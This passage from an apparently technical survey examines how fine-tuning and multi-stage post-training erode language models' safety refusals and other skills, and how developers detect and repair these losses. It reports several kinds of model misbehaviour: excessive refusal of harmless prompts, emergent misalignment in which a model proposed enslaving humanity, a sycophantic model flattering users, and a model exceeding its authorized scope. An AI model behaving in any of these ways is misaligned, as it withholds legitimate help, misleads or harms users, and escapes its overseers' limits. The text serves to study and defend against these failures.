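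The safety test used 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 read each answer alongside the policy and scored its harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Model | New data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
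| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

For each dataset, Qi and colleagues used the same system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) in training and in both tests, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected. Training on deliberately harmful examples removes refusals far more thoroughly, but that is misuse rather than accidental loss.

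### Repetitions on newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues ran the same 330 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They fine-tuned each model on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests answered, then accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic subjects.

| Model | Examples | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
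|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 6.2 / 68.6 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 2.4 / 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5,000 | 71.2 / 28.0 | 44.8 / 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 7.3 / 74.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 63.6 / 69.7 | 4.5 / 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,000 | 57.9 / 50.6 | 9.1 / 71.7 |

Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples for 25 steps removed most refusals. It also lowered Llama's MMLU score by almost 14 points, though Guo and colleagues describe the damage to other abilities as comparatively mild. After 5,000 examples, Llama scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Runs that damage a model this badly are a poor guide to what a careful developer should expect. The LoRA runs are more realistic, and in those the two models differed widely after 5,000 examples.

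Results also vary with the new task. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), Farn, Su and colleagues trained three models with LoRA on four kinds of data, tested them on the same requests, and scored the answers with a safety classifier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 1.2% of the requests before training, 38.9% after training on conversations between patients and doctors, and 3.5% after training on software-tool calls. Gemma-2-2B never answered more than 5.8%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K math problems.

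The highest recent figure is for models that process sound, where *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a rise from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The researchers had selected harmless training data that closely resembled harmful content, so this result is closer to a worst case than to an ordinary update. None of these tests cover the largest current assistants, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether those lose refusals as easily.

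### Why refusals are easy to lose

One explanation is that a refusal depends on its first few words. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), which examined Llama 2 and Gemma models, argues that safety training mostly affects the opening tokens of an answer. If a model opens with a refusal 99% of the time, and gives a harmful answer 95% of the time when it opens any other way, it gives harmful answers to about 1% of harmful requests. If fine-tuning lowers the share of refusal openings to 70%, that rate rises to 0.30 × 0.95, or 28.5%, even though the model behaves the same way after each kind of opening. Instruction data could easily have this effect, because nearly every training answer starts by complying.

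If this explanation is right, forcing the old opening should bring refusals back. Guo and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama 3.1 that they had given extra safety training before the 100 Alpaca examples. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the harmful-answer rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. The result fits the explanation, but the test needs a control with harmless requests, because any model that has just written an apology is likely to refuse, whatever the user asked.

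Safety training can affect later parts of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of DPO that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. The resulting models better resisted attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, but that doesn't establish that their refusals would also survive fine-tuning.

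Another explanation is that learning the new task pushes the weights in directions that weaken refusals. The dot product between old and new gradients detects this interference. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracked the two gradients during fine-tuning and found that they conflicted. If this explanation is right, a developer should be able to protect refusals by choosing examples whose gradients conflict little with the old ones.

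Guo and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on less conflicting examples preserves safety behavior, using two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by conflict. After fine-tuning on 100 random examples, the standard Llama 3.1 gave harmful answers 76.2% of the time. With the 100 least conflicting examples, the rate was 52.7% under one ranking and 66.7% under the other. In the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples, however, the second ranking led to a higher rate than random examples did, 70.6% compared with 63.4%. Conflict apparently affects how much safety behavior is lost, but avoiding the most conflicting examples doesn't prevent the loss.

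Any change to the weights may disrupt refusals more than it disrupts other behavior. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a chat model's weights. At a certain level of noise, the model stopped refusing, while its general performance was declining only slowly. In terms of the curvature formula, the loss on refusals curves upward more steeply than the loss on ordinary tasks, so the same displacement raises it more.

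Guo and colleagues attribute this fragility to the last layers, which they think turn the recognition of danger into a refusal. After fine-tuning, their measure of curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. However, they estimate curvature from squared gradients on refusal text, which grow whenever the model gives refusals less probability. If the probability of a refusal token falls from 0.99 to 0.5, the gradient on its score rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square becomes 2,500 times larger. The loss of refusals could therefore have caused the rise in measured curvature.

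Copying the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That state determines the next token almost by itself, so nearly any explanation would predict this result.

Another proposed cause is the prompt format. Developers train refusals inside a particular chat layout, often with a system prompt about safety. If refusals are tied to that layout, fine-tuning should weaken them most under the prompt used during fine-tuning and less under a different one. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama 2-Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned the models on math problems, medical conversations or general instructions without a safety prompt. Adding one only at test time significantly reduced the rise in unsafe answers.

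*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives indirect support for the role of format. The researchers inserted the markers that open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. A simple classifier could detect harmful content much more reliably from the model's internal state at those markers than at the answer's own words. But format can't be the whole cause, because Farn and colleagues kept each model's own chat layout in training and testing, and Llama 3 still lost many refusals.

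### How much depends on the training settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the loss of safety behavior. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly in the ordinary way, it answered 16.0% of harmful requests. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and gradient accumulation (averaging several batches before each step) reduced this to 4.6%. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following scored from 1 to 10, also rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, better settings reduced harmful answers from 18.5% to 8.1% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.98 to 4.67.

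Qi and colleagues found that a higher learning rate and smaller batches generally increased the harm. Guo and colleagues used a high learning rate (0.00005) and small batches (20) for full fine-tuning, with five passes over the data, which probably explains much of their 75%. But the original Llama 2 experiment used Meta's recommended settings, a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128, and its harmful-answer rate still reached 16.1% on Alpaca. Recommended settings may not be the safest, but a developer who follows them has no obvious reason to expect trouble.

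The choice of training data also affects how much safety behavior survives. In Farn and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3 answered 38.9% of harmful requests after medical training and 11.7% after code training, with the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps. Kim and colleagues found almost no loss when they trained Llama 2 on ORCA, another instruction dataset. It answered 0.0% of harmful requests after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. ORCA resembled safety data more closely than Alpaca and Dolly do, but the similarity was so low that Kim and colleagues doubt it explains the difference.

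Good settings also helped less on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around refusals. The best-tuned Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 48.9% of them, compared with 57.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 66.7% and 83.1%. This comparison omits the models' rates before fine-tuning, so some of these failures may not be due to forgetting.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive theoretical limits on how much safety a model can keep while it gains a new capability. The limits depend on how similar the datasets are and on the shape of the loss. If they are right, careful settings can reduce the damage to safety but cannot always prevent it. The choice of training method might help more. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* claims that reinforcement learning on tasks with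 checkable answers preserves refusals, which would be consistent with the finding that on-policy training causes little forgetting of other abilities.

### What the remedies keep and what they cost

The table collects results from three studies that used different requests and scoring, so each row is best read on its own. Harmful-answer rates are percentages. The last column gives the score on the new task, or on MT-Bench for Dolly, first with ordinary fine-tuning and then with the remedy.

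| Remedy | Model and new data | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | With remedy | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 safety examples mixed in | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 19.7 | – |
| Replay of safety examples | Llama 2 7B, Dolly | – | 16.0 | 4.8 | 4.46 → 4.30 |
| Merging | Llama 3 8B, medical | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 | 0.571 → 0.574 |
| Merging | Llama 3 8B, reasoning | 1.2 | 12.4 | 6.4 | 67.8 → 69.2 |
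| Merging | Llama 3 8B, code | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 74.2 → 75.3 |
| Merging | Qwen2.5 7B, reasoning | 9.1 | 17.9 | 12.3 | 65.9 → 67.0 |

Mixing in safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, is a form of replay. In Qi and colleagues' test, it removed less than half of the added harm, and doubling the number of examples to 1,000 gave a slightly worse result of 22.1%. They think imitating sample refusals can't fully replace the reinforcement learning that made the original model safe. Replay worked better in Kim and colleagues' test on Llama 2, though it slightly lowered the MT-Bench score. A stricter method, A-GEM, uses gradients from stored safety examples to correct each training step. It cut harmful answers to 0.6% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 4.46 to 3.81.

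Lyu and colleagues propose adding a safety prompt only after fine-tuning, which requires no safety data or extra training. This works only where the developer controls the prompt, since anyone who runs the model without it loses the protection. Another approach, proposed in the 2024 study of early tokens, limits how far fine-tuning can change the probabilities of an answer's first tokens. This should interfere little with learning the new task when answers are long. If the task requires one-word labels, though, the first tokens are the whole answer, so the limit would directly hinder learning.

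Farn and colleagues' remedy is to average the fine-tuned model with the model before tuning, using the linear interpolation described in the previous section. They chose the fine-tuned model's share of the average by validation score on the new task, and the averaged Llama 3 beat the fine-tuned one on all four tasks. Averaging also restored most of the instruction-following ability that Llama 3 had lost. These results are much better than those from the merges Harmon and colleagues tried. A likely reason is that most of Farn and colleagues' models had trained for only 500 steps with a small LoRA adapter, so their weights had probably changed much less.

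Choosing the share by task score doesn't guarantee safety. On the medical task, spherical interpolation with the share chosen this way still left a harmful-answer rate of 24.3%. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers, using a separate model trained on safety data. In tests on four models, it balanced safety and task performance better than other defenses, but the developer has to train the safe model first.

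Kim and colleagues average weights during training instead, and report a harmful-answer rate of 2.7% on Dolly with an MT-Bench score of 4.33. Their explanation is that the average retains the original model's safety. After each step, they set

new average = η × previous average + (1 − η) × current weights

with η at 0.25. By this formula, the original weights' share after ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, about one millionth. Either the program did something different from the printed formula, or the benefit comes from somewhere else.

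Developers can also restore refusals after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues brought the harmful-answer rate back to 0% with 10 safety examples after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and with 50 after fine-tuning on 5,000. They take this as evidence that the model still recognizes harmful requests. In the audio study, fine-tuning also suppressed refusals but preserved the detection of harm, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior within the weights rather than erasing it. Quick recovery alone is weaker evidence of this, as it was in Zheng and colleagues' test with ten refusals.

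### Why the refusal rate can mislead

Because a model that refuses every request would score a perfect 0% on all these tests, Kim and colleagues also gave their models harmless but complex prompts. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B after training on Dolly.

| Method | Harmful requests answered | Success on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.0% | 80.5% |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 74.8% |
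| LoRA | 3.7% | 73.3% |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 67.6% |
| Averaging during training | 2.5% | 80.0% |

Most of the safer models did worse on the harmless prompts, so some of their apparent safety is probably general caution. The original chat model may have been just as cautious. In that case, the better settings preserved its old behavior, including excessive caution that ordinary fine-tuning happened to reduce.

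A model can also look safer because it has become less capable. Qi and colleagues found that more passes over Alpaca did not necessarily increase harmful answers, and they suggest that overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests as well. In Guo and colleagues' Llama with 256 extra safety examples, the harmful-answer rate was 85.7% after 100 Alpaca examples and 74.8% after 5,000, but MMLU accuracy was also lower after 5,000, at 30.6% compared with 52.5%.

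Scoring methods add uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' main figures come from a search for refusal phrases, which counts nonsense as harmful and an apology followed by a harmful answer as safe. Qi and colleagues count only the most harmful answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that fine-tuning also makes safety evaluations less consistent, so small differences between checkpoints deserve little weight.

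### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also create new bad behavior. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's 2026 summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical views, for example, it proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

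Unlike a model trained on insecure code, a model that has lost its refusals gives harmful answers only when a user makes a harmful request. Betley, Tan and colleagues compared the two in an earlier version of *Emergent Misalignment*. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the insecure-code models did. Models trained on the same kind of code for a stated educational purpose also did not give misaligned answers, so the apparent intent behind the examples seems to matter.

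Emergent misalignment also appears in base models, which never had safety training, so forgetting that training can't fully explain it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes later studies that trace the misalignment to a single direction in a model's internal activations, or to a "toxic persona" feature that researchers can turn down to suppress the behavior. Developers also need to test the updated model with ordinary open-ended questions, because testing only with harmful requests can miss this failure.

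## How multi-stage post-training pipelines find and repair regressions

Large models now go through several stages of post-training, such as stages for instruction following, conversation and programming. Each stage can cause regressions, meaning that the model measures worse at something than an earlier checkpoint did. Nvidia's view changed between its two reports on the Nemotron-Cascade models. The first, from 2025, described reinforcement learning in one domain after another as remarkably resistant to catastrophic forgetting. A few months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that skills still drifted as they added training tasks, so they put a repair stage in the middle of the sequence.

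### Which stages harmed which skills

Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. After SFT, Nvidia trained it in this order:

| Stage | Training material | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Instructions a program can check, such as a word limit | 180 |
| Mixed domains | Science questions (55%), software tools (30%), structured output (15%) | 70 |
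| Distillation (repair) | Prompts from several domains | 40–50 |
| Human preferences (RLHF) | Conversations scored by a reward model | 30 |
| Long context | Questions about long documents | 30 |
| Code | Hard competition problems | – |
| Software engineering | Bugs in real code repositories | – |

All the stages except distillation use reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues ordered the stages to limit the harm they do to one another and to maximize performance in the highest-priority domains. Training on checkable instructions lowered scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, but later preference training barely affected instruction-following. They therefore trained instruction-following first, so that preference training could repair the drop in ArenaHard scores. The first Nemotron-Cascade model used a different order. They argue that no order is best for every model,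 because better SFT data and harder tasks had changed how theirs behaved.

Only some forms of preference training were harmless. When the team ran it on answers with and without written reasoning, instruction-following dropped so far that the model could not recover all its earlier gains. The final recipe used only answers with reasoning and added a small KL penalty. The difference between these two versions may be why the report describes the effect of preference training on instruction-following as negligible in one place and a partial tradeoff in another.

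Some reinforcement learning with checkable answers made the model's reasoning shorter and less varied, which could lower its math scores. The safety of mixing domains evidently depends on which domains are mixed. Adding other domains to the long-context stage hurt unrelated benchmarks, so the team limited that stage to long documents, but mixing science questions, tool use and structured output caused no losses that the team noticed.

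The report describes most of these losses without scores, but instruction-following is an exception. The model scored 83.1% on IFBench, a test of checkable instructions, after the first stage of training and 82.9% after the six later stages. The net drop was only 0.2 percentage points, though one of those six stages was meant to repair losses.

### Distilling from the best earlier checkpoints

The repair stage extends on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores each token the student writes, to several teachers. For each domain, Yang and colleagues looked for the checkpoint with the best validation score and sent that domain's prompts to it:

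- For math, the teacher was the model straight after SFT, before any reinforcement learning.
- For conversation, it was a copy of the SFT model that had gone through preference training separately.
- For instructions, science questions and tools, it was a checkpoint from after the first two reinforcement learning stages.

These choices show that the stage taught the model something new as well as repairing regressions. The best math teacher was the oldest checkpoint, which suggests that the first two stages had lowered the model's math ability, or at least not improved it, and that distillation restored an earlier skill. The conversation teacher came from a side branch, so the student also learned something that the main sequence had not yet taught it.

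All three teachers share the student's vocabulary, and they started from the same weights. One program generates the student's answers and another trains it, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. To account for this, the team multiplies each token's score by the ratio of the training program's probability to the generating program's, and ignores the token if the ratio is below 0.5 or above 2. For example, if the training program assigns a token a probability of 0.25 and the generating program assigns it 0.20, the token's score is multiplied by 1.25. If the training program instead assigns it 0.05, the ratio is 0.25 and the token is ignored.

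Distillation raised scores faster than more reinforcement learning from the same starting checkpoint. The table shows results on two parts of ArenaHard.

| Method | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Preference training | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Preference training | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

In runs that used only math prompts, GRPO raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 89.9% to 91.0% in 25 steps, and distillation reached 92.0% within 30 steps. AIME has only 30 problems, so the one-point difference between the two methods is about a third of a problem.

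Each distillation step also used fewer answers, 512 compared with 2,048 in the pipeline's preference stage. If the comparison run also used 2,048 per step, distillation needed about a twelfth as many answers as 160 steps of preference training. But these figures don't include training the conversation teacher, which had itself gone through preference training. Distillation can move a skill from one checkpoint to another with little compute, but it requires a checkpoint already trained to have that skill.

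The comparison is a controlled test of speed. It does not show how much drift would have remained in the finished model without the repair stage, because Yang and colleagues do not report results for the full pipeline without it. The preference stage that came next might have restored conversational quality anyway. The finished model beats Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia built from the same base model, on nearly every benchmark, but the two also differ in SFT data and reinforcement learning.

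### Repairing at the end, or avoiding the sequence

*GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on a model with 744 billion weights, describes a pipeline that ends with distillation. Three stages of reinforcement learning follow SFT, the first for reasoning, the second for long tasks such as coding and web search, and the third for general quality. The distillation stage then uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, with prompts drawn from those stages' training sets.

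GLM-5's last stage makes a small change to the GRPO training formula. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same weight, called its advantage, based on how the answer scored against the others in its group. The last stage instead gives each token its own advantage, ln(teacher's probability / student's probability), which is the usual log-ratio score in on-policy distillation.

Suppose a wrong solution contains 300 sensible tokens and one bad one. The teacher and student give the sensible tokens similar probabilities, so those tokens' advantages are near zero. If the student gave the bad token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.03, its advantage is ln(0.05), or −3.0. Training therefore concentrates on the mistake, whereas GRPO would push down all 301 tokens equally. The new formula also doesn't need a group of answers to compare, so a batch of 1,024 answers can cover 1,024 different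 prompts, instead of 32 with the reasoning stage's groups of 32.

The report says that this stage quickly recovers earlier skills, but its description of the stage includes no before-and-after scores. Running it last has one clear advantage over Nvidia's placement, because no later stage can undo the repair, whereas Nemotron-Cascade 2 went through four more stages after distillation. The drawback is that the developer has to store a checkpoint from every stage that will serve as a teacher until the final stage.

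In its 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek described merging reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences into a single stage, which it said avoids the forgetting that comes with multi-stage training. Training on everything together removes the simplest cause of forgetting by keeping old tasks in the data, but Nvidia's trouble with the long-context mixture is a reason to doubt that it always prevents forgetting.

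DeepSeek changed the design in its next model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for domains such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction-following, each trained by SFT and then GRPO. A single student then learns from all of them by on-policy distillation that minimizes reverse KL. The experts cannot overwrite one another because each has its own weights, but any conflict between them appears when the student is trained to imitate them all. The developer also needs every expert to be available during distillation.

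| Pipeline | Protection against forgetting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Stage order, with distillation midway | Controlled test of distillation's speed; the rest is Nvidia's account |
| GLM-5 | Distillation as the last stage | Developer's account |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | One mixed reinforcement learning stage | Developer's account |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Separate experts combined by distillation | Developer's account |

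### A controlled comparison on a small model

Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, points out that neither GLM-5's report nor DeepSeek-V4's compares the two designs, and does so with a model of 1.5 billion weights. The teachers were five public expert models, all trained from this same small model, for logic, math, code, safety and instruction-following. The student learned the domains in that order, and 14 benchmarks measured the result. The main setups were:

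- In sequential distillation, the student learned from one expert at a time.
- In joint distillation, it learned from all five together, as in DeepSeek-V4.
- Recovery added a last stage to the sequence, taught by checkpoints saved after each domain, as in GLM-5.
- In replay, the student also answered prompts from earlier domains during each new stage, and the model from the end of the previous stage scored those answers. This requires only one stored model and the old prompts, without answers.

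The table includes two merges, discussed below. "Safe" is the percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged safe on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. "Helpful" is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. Scores come from one training run per method.

| Method | Steps | Average | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.72 | 12.9 | 89.4 |
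| Sequential | 104 | 42.87 | 12.2 | 94.7 |
| Replay, shared budget | 132 | 46.66 | 48.3 | 83.1 |
| Replay, 3 steps per old domain | 138 | 48.12 | 84.6 | 42.9 |
| Replay, 7 steps per old domain | 174 | 48.95 | 91.1 | 26.8 |
| Recovery | 139 | 48.64 | 95.2 | 21.0 |
| Joint | 208 | 49.02 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| TIES merge, stage by stage | 0 | 50.42 | 19.6 | 97.3 |
| TIES merge of all five experts | 0 | 52.29 | 58.6 | 86.1 |

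Sequential distillation ended 6.2 points below joint distillation. The joint run was twice as long, but a joint run of equal length still scored 6.0 points higher in a single evaluation, so most of the gap came from learning the domains one after another.

Replay closed 3.8 points of the gap when the earlier domains shared seven replay steps per stage. By the fifth stage, logic, math and code received two steps each and safety received one. Giving each earlier domain seven steps closed 5.8 points on average over two training runs, and recovery closed 5.9. Qiu treats these two results as equivalent. Three steps per domain scored 1.5 points higher than the shared budget with only six more replay steps in total (34 compared with 28). Replay's effect therefore depends on how it is spread over domains and prompts as well as on the total amount.

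A fixed share becomes expensive in a long sequence. With b replay steps per earlier domain and K stages, the total is

b × K(K − 1)/2

For seven steps and five stages, this gives a total of 70 steps. For 15 stages it gives 735, more than twice the 315 steps spent on new material. Recovery would need only 105 steps for 15 domains, but also 15 stored models. A company updating a released model may no longer have the old experts or checkpoints, in which case replay from the released model is the practical choice.

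Much of the forgetting in the sequential run was temporary. The average on the nine logic, math and code benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 39.5 in the safety stage, then rose to 45.5 after the instruction-following stage, with no attempt at repair. But after only 21 steps of instruction-following training, the model was about as likely to answer harmful requests as the starting model. It had presumably learned to refuse by the end of the safety stage, because the checkpoint from that point could be used to teach it to refuse again during recovery.

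Distilling from an old checkpoint brings back its faults as well as its skills. The safety expert answered only 25.2% of the harmless requests, and the methods that restored its refusals also restored this excessive caution. Two of the three safety benchmarks reward refusal, so the plain average favors cautious models. When Qiu weighted refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones equally, replay with the shared budget scored 48.5, ahead of replay with seven steps at 47.5 and recovery at 46.9.

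The 0.4-point gap between joint distillation and recovery on the plain average could be noise. Apart from model storage, this result gives little reason to prefer DeepSeek-V4's design to GLM-5's. However, the experiment covers only one small model and one order of domains, and its student copied finished experts, whereas GLM-5 and Nemotron-Cascade learn most of their skills by reinforcement learning, which tends to cause less forgetting.

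Other tests give mixed results on whether joint distillation works better than training in sequence. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared joint distillation with sequential reinforcement learning on the same domains. On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 matches each domain's expert, joint distillation scored 0.937 and the sequence scored 0.775. But in *PMOPD* (2026), which blocks updates along directions that earlier tasks used, the best single pass through the tasks in order scored 65.8 and joint distillation scored 64.4. *ACLArena* (2026) compares distillation from earlier checkpoints with self-distillation and merging over a four-stage sequence. It proposes replaying stored examples of good work and sending requests to separate LoRA adapters.

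### The merge that won on average

TIES, a merging method that requires no training, beat every trained method in Qiu's main comparison. It trims each expert's weight changes and resolves conflicts between their signs. Its merge of all five experts scored 3.3 points higher than joint distillation. Conditions were close to ideal for merging, since all the experts started from the student and the size of their changes was at most 0.5% of the size of the student's weights. Ma and colleagues found that distillation beat merging on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

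Merging the experts one stage at a time also gave a higher average score than any trained method, but the classifier labeled the model's responses safe on only 19.6% of the StrongREJECT prompts. A likely cause is TIES trimming, which keeps only the largest 20% of the accumulated changes at each stage. The safety expert's changes were about a third the size of the math expert's, so many of them may have fallen below the cutoff when the instruction-following expert was added. A developer who picked a model by its average score would have chosen this one over the replay model, which was safe on 91.1% of the prompts.

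### Checks before and after a release

A regression can only be repaired once someone has found it. A basic release check has five parts:

1. Fix a test suite, including the prompts, sampling settings and scoring program.
2. Run the new model and the current release on it, and compare each skill separately.
3. Decide in advance which drops will block the release, with thresholds larger than the noise.
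4. Give the new model to a small share of users first, and widen access in steps.
5. Keep the old model ready, so that a rollback takes hours and not weeks.

Qiu's measurements show how to set a noise threshold. Repeated evaluations of the same checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.28 points on the 14-benchmark average. With three evaluations of each model, a difference has to exceed

2.02 × 0.28 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.46 points

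to fall outside the range that noise alone would produce 95% of the time. With one evaluation each, the threshold is 0.80. Single benchmarks need wider margins. For MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 scored answers, the threshold was 2.7 points even with three evaluations. Repeating the training adds more noise, and a comparison of methods trained twice each needed a gap of 1.03 points on the overall average. Evaluation noise is enough for deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint, but a claim that one training method is better has to allow for both.

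Testing many skills raises the chance of a false alarm. If 14 independent tests each have a 5% chance of flagging a model that has not changed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. A failed test is therefore worth repeating with fresh samples before it blocks a release.

Comparing answers question by question makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a new model loses 60 correct answers and gains 40 on a 1,000-question test. If losses and gains were equally likely, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10, so a net loss of 20 is probably real. If the model lost 260 and gained 240, the net loss would still be 20, but the standard deviation would be about 22, so chance could easily explain the loss. The 260 lost answers might still matter to people who relied on them.

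Some score drops come from the scoring program. During the math stage of Qiu's sequential run, the MuSR score fell from 46.7 to 35.6. The student had begun to put its final answer in a box, as math problems usually require, but the program searched for a line containing "answer:". When Qiu also counted boxed answers, the score was 47.8. The student's reasoning had not declined, though any customer's software that relied on the old format would have broken.

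Finding rare failures takes far more conversations than a test suite provides. If a model fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of producing the failure at least once, and someone still has to notice it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in a post the following month, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

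The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the update caused a regression by weakening a restraint that earlier training had maintained, but OpenAI did not describe it as catastrophic forgetting.

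OpenAI's tests before deployment looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were good. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy, because people tend to give high ratings to a model that has learned to please them.

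The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback discards the whole update, including useful changes, but it does not require knowing which change caused the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavior problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

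In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. A model can fail such a test without having forgotten anything, and its predecessor may have been no better. Release checks therefore need some fixed limits as well as comparisons with the previous model.
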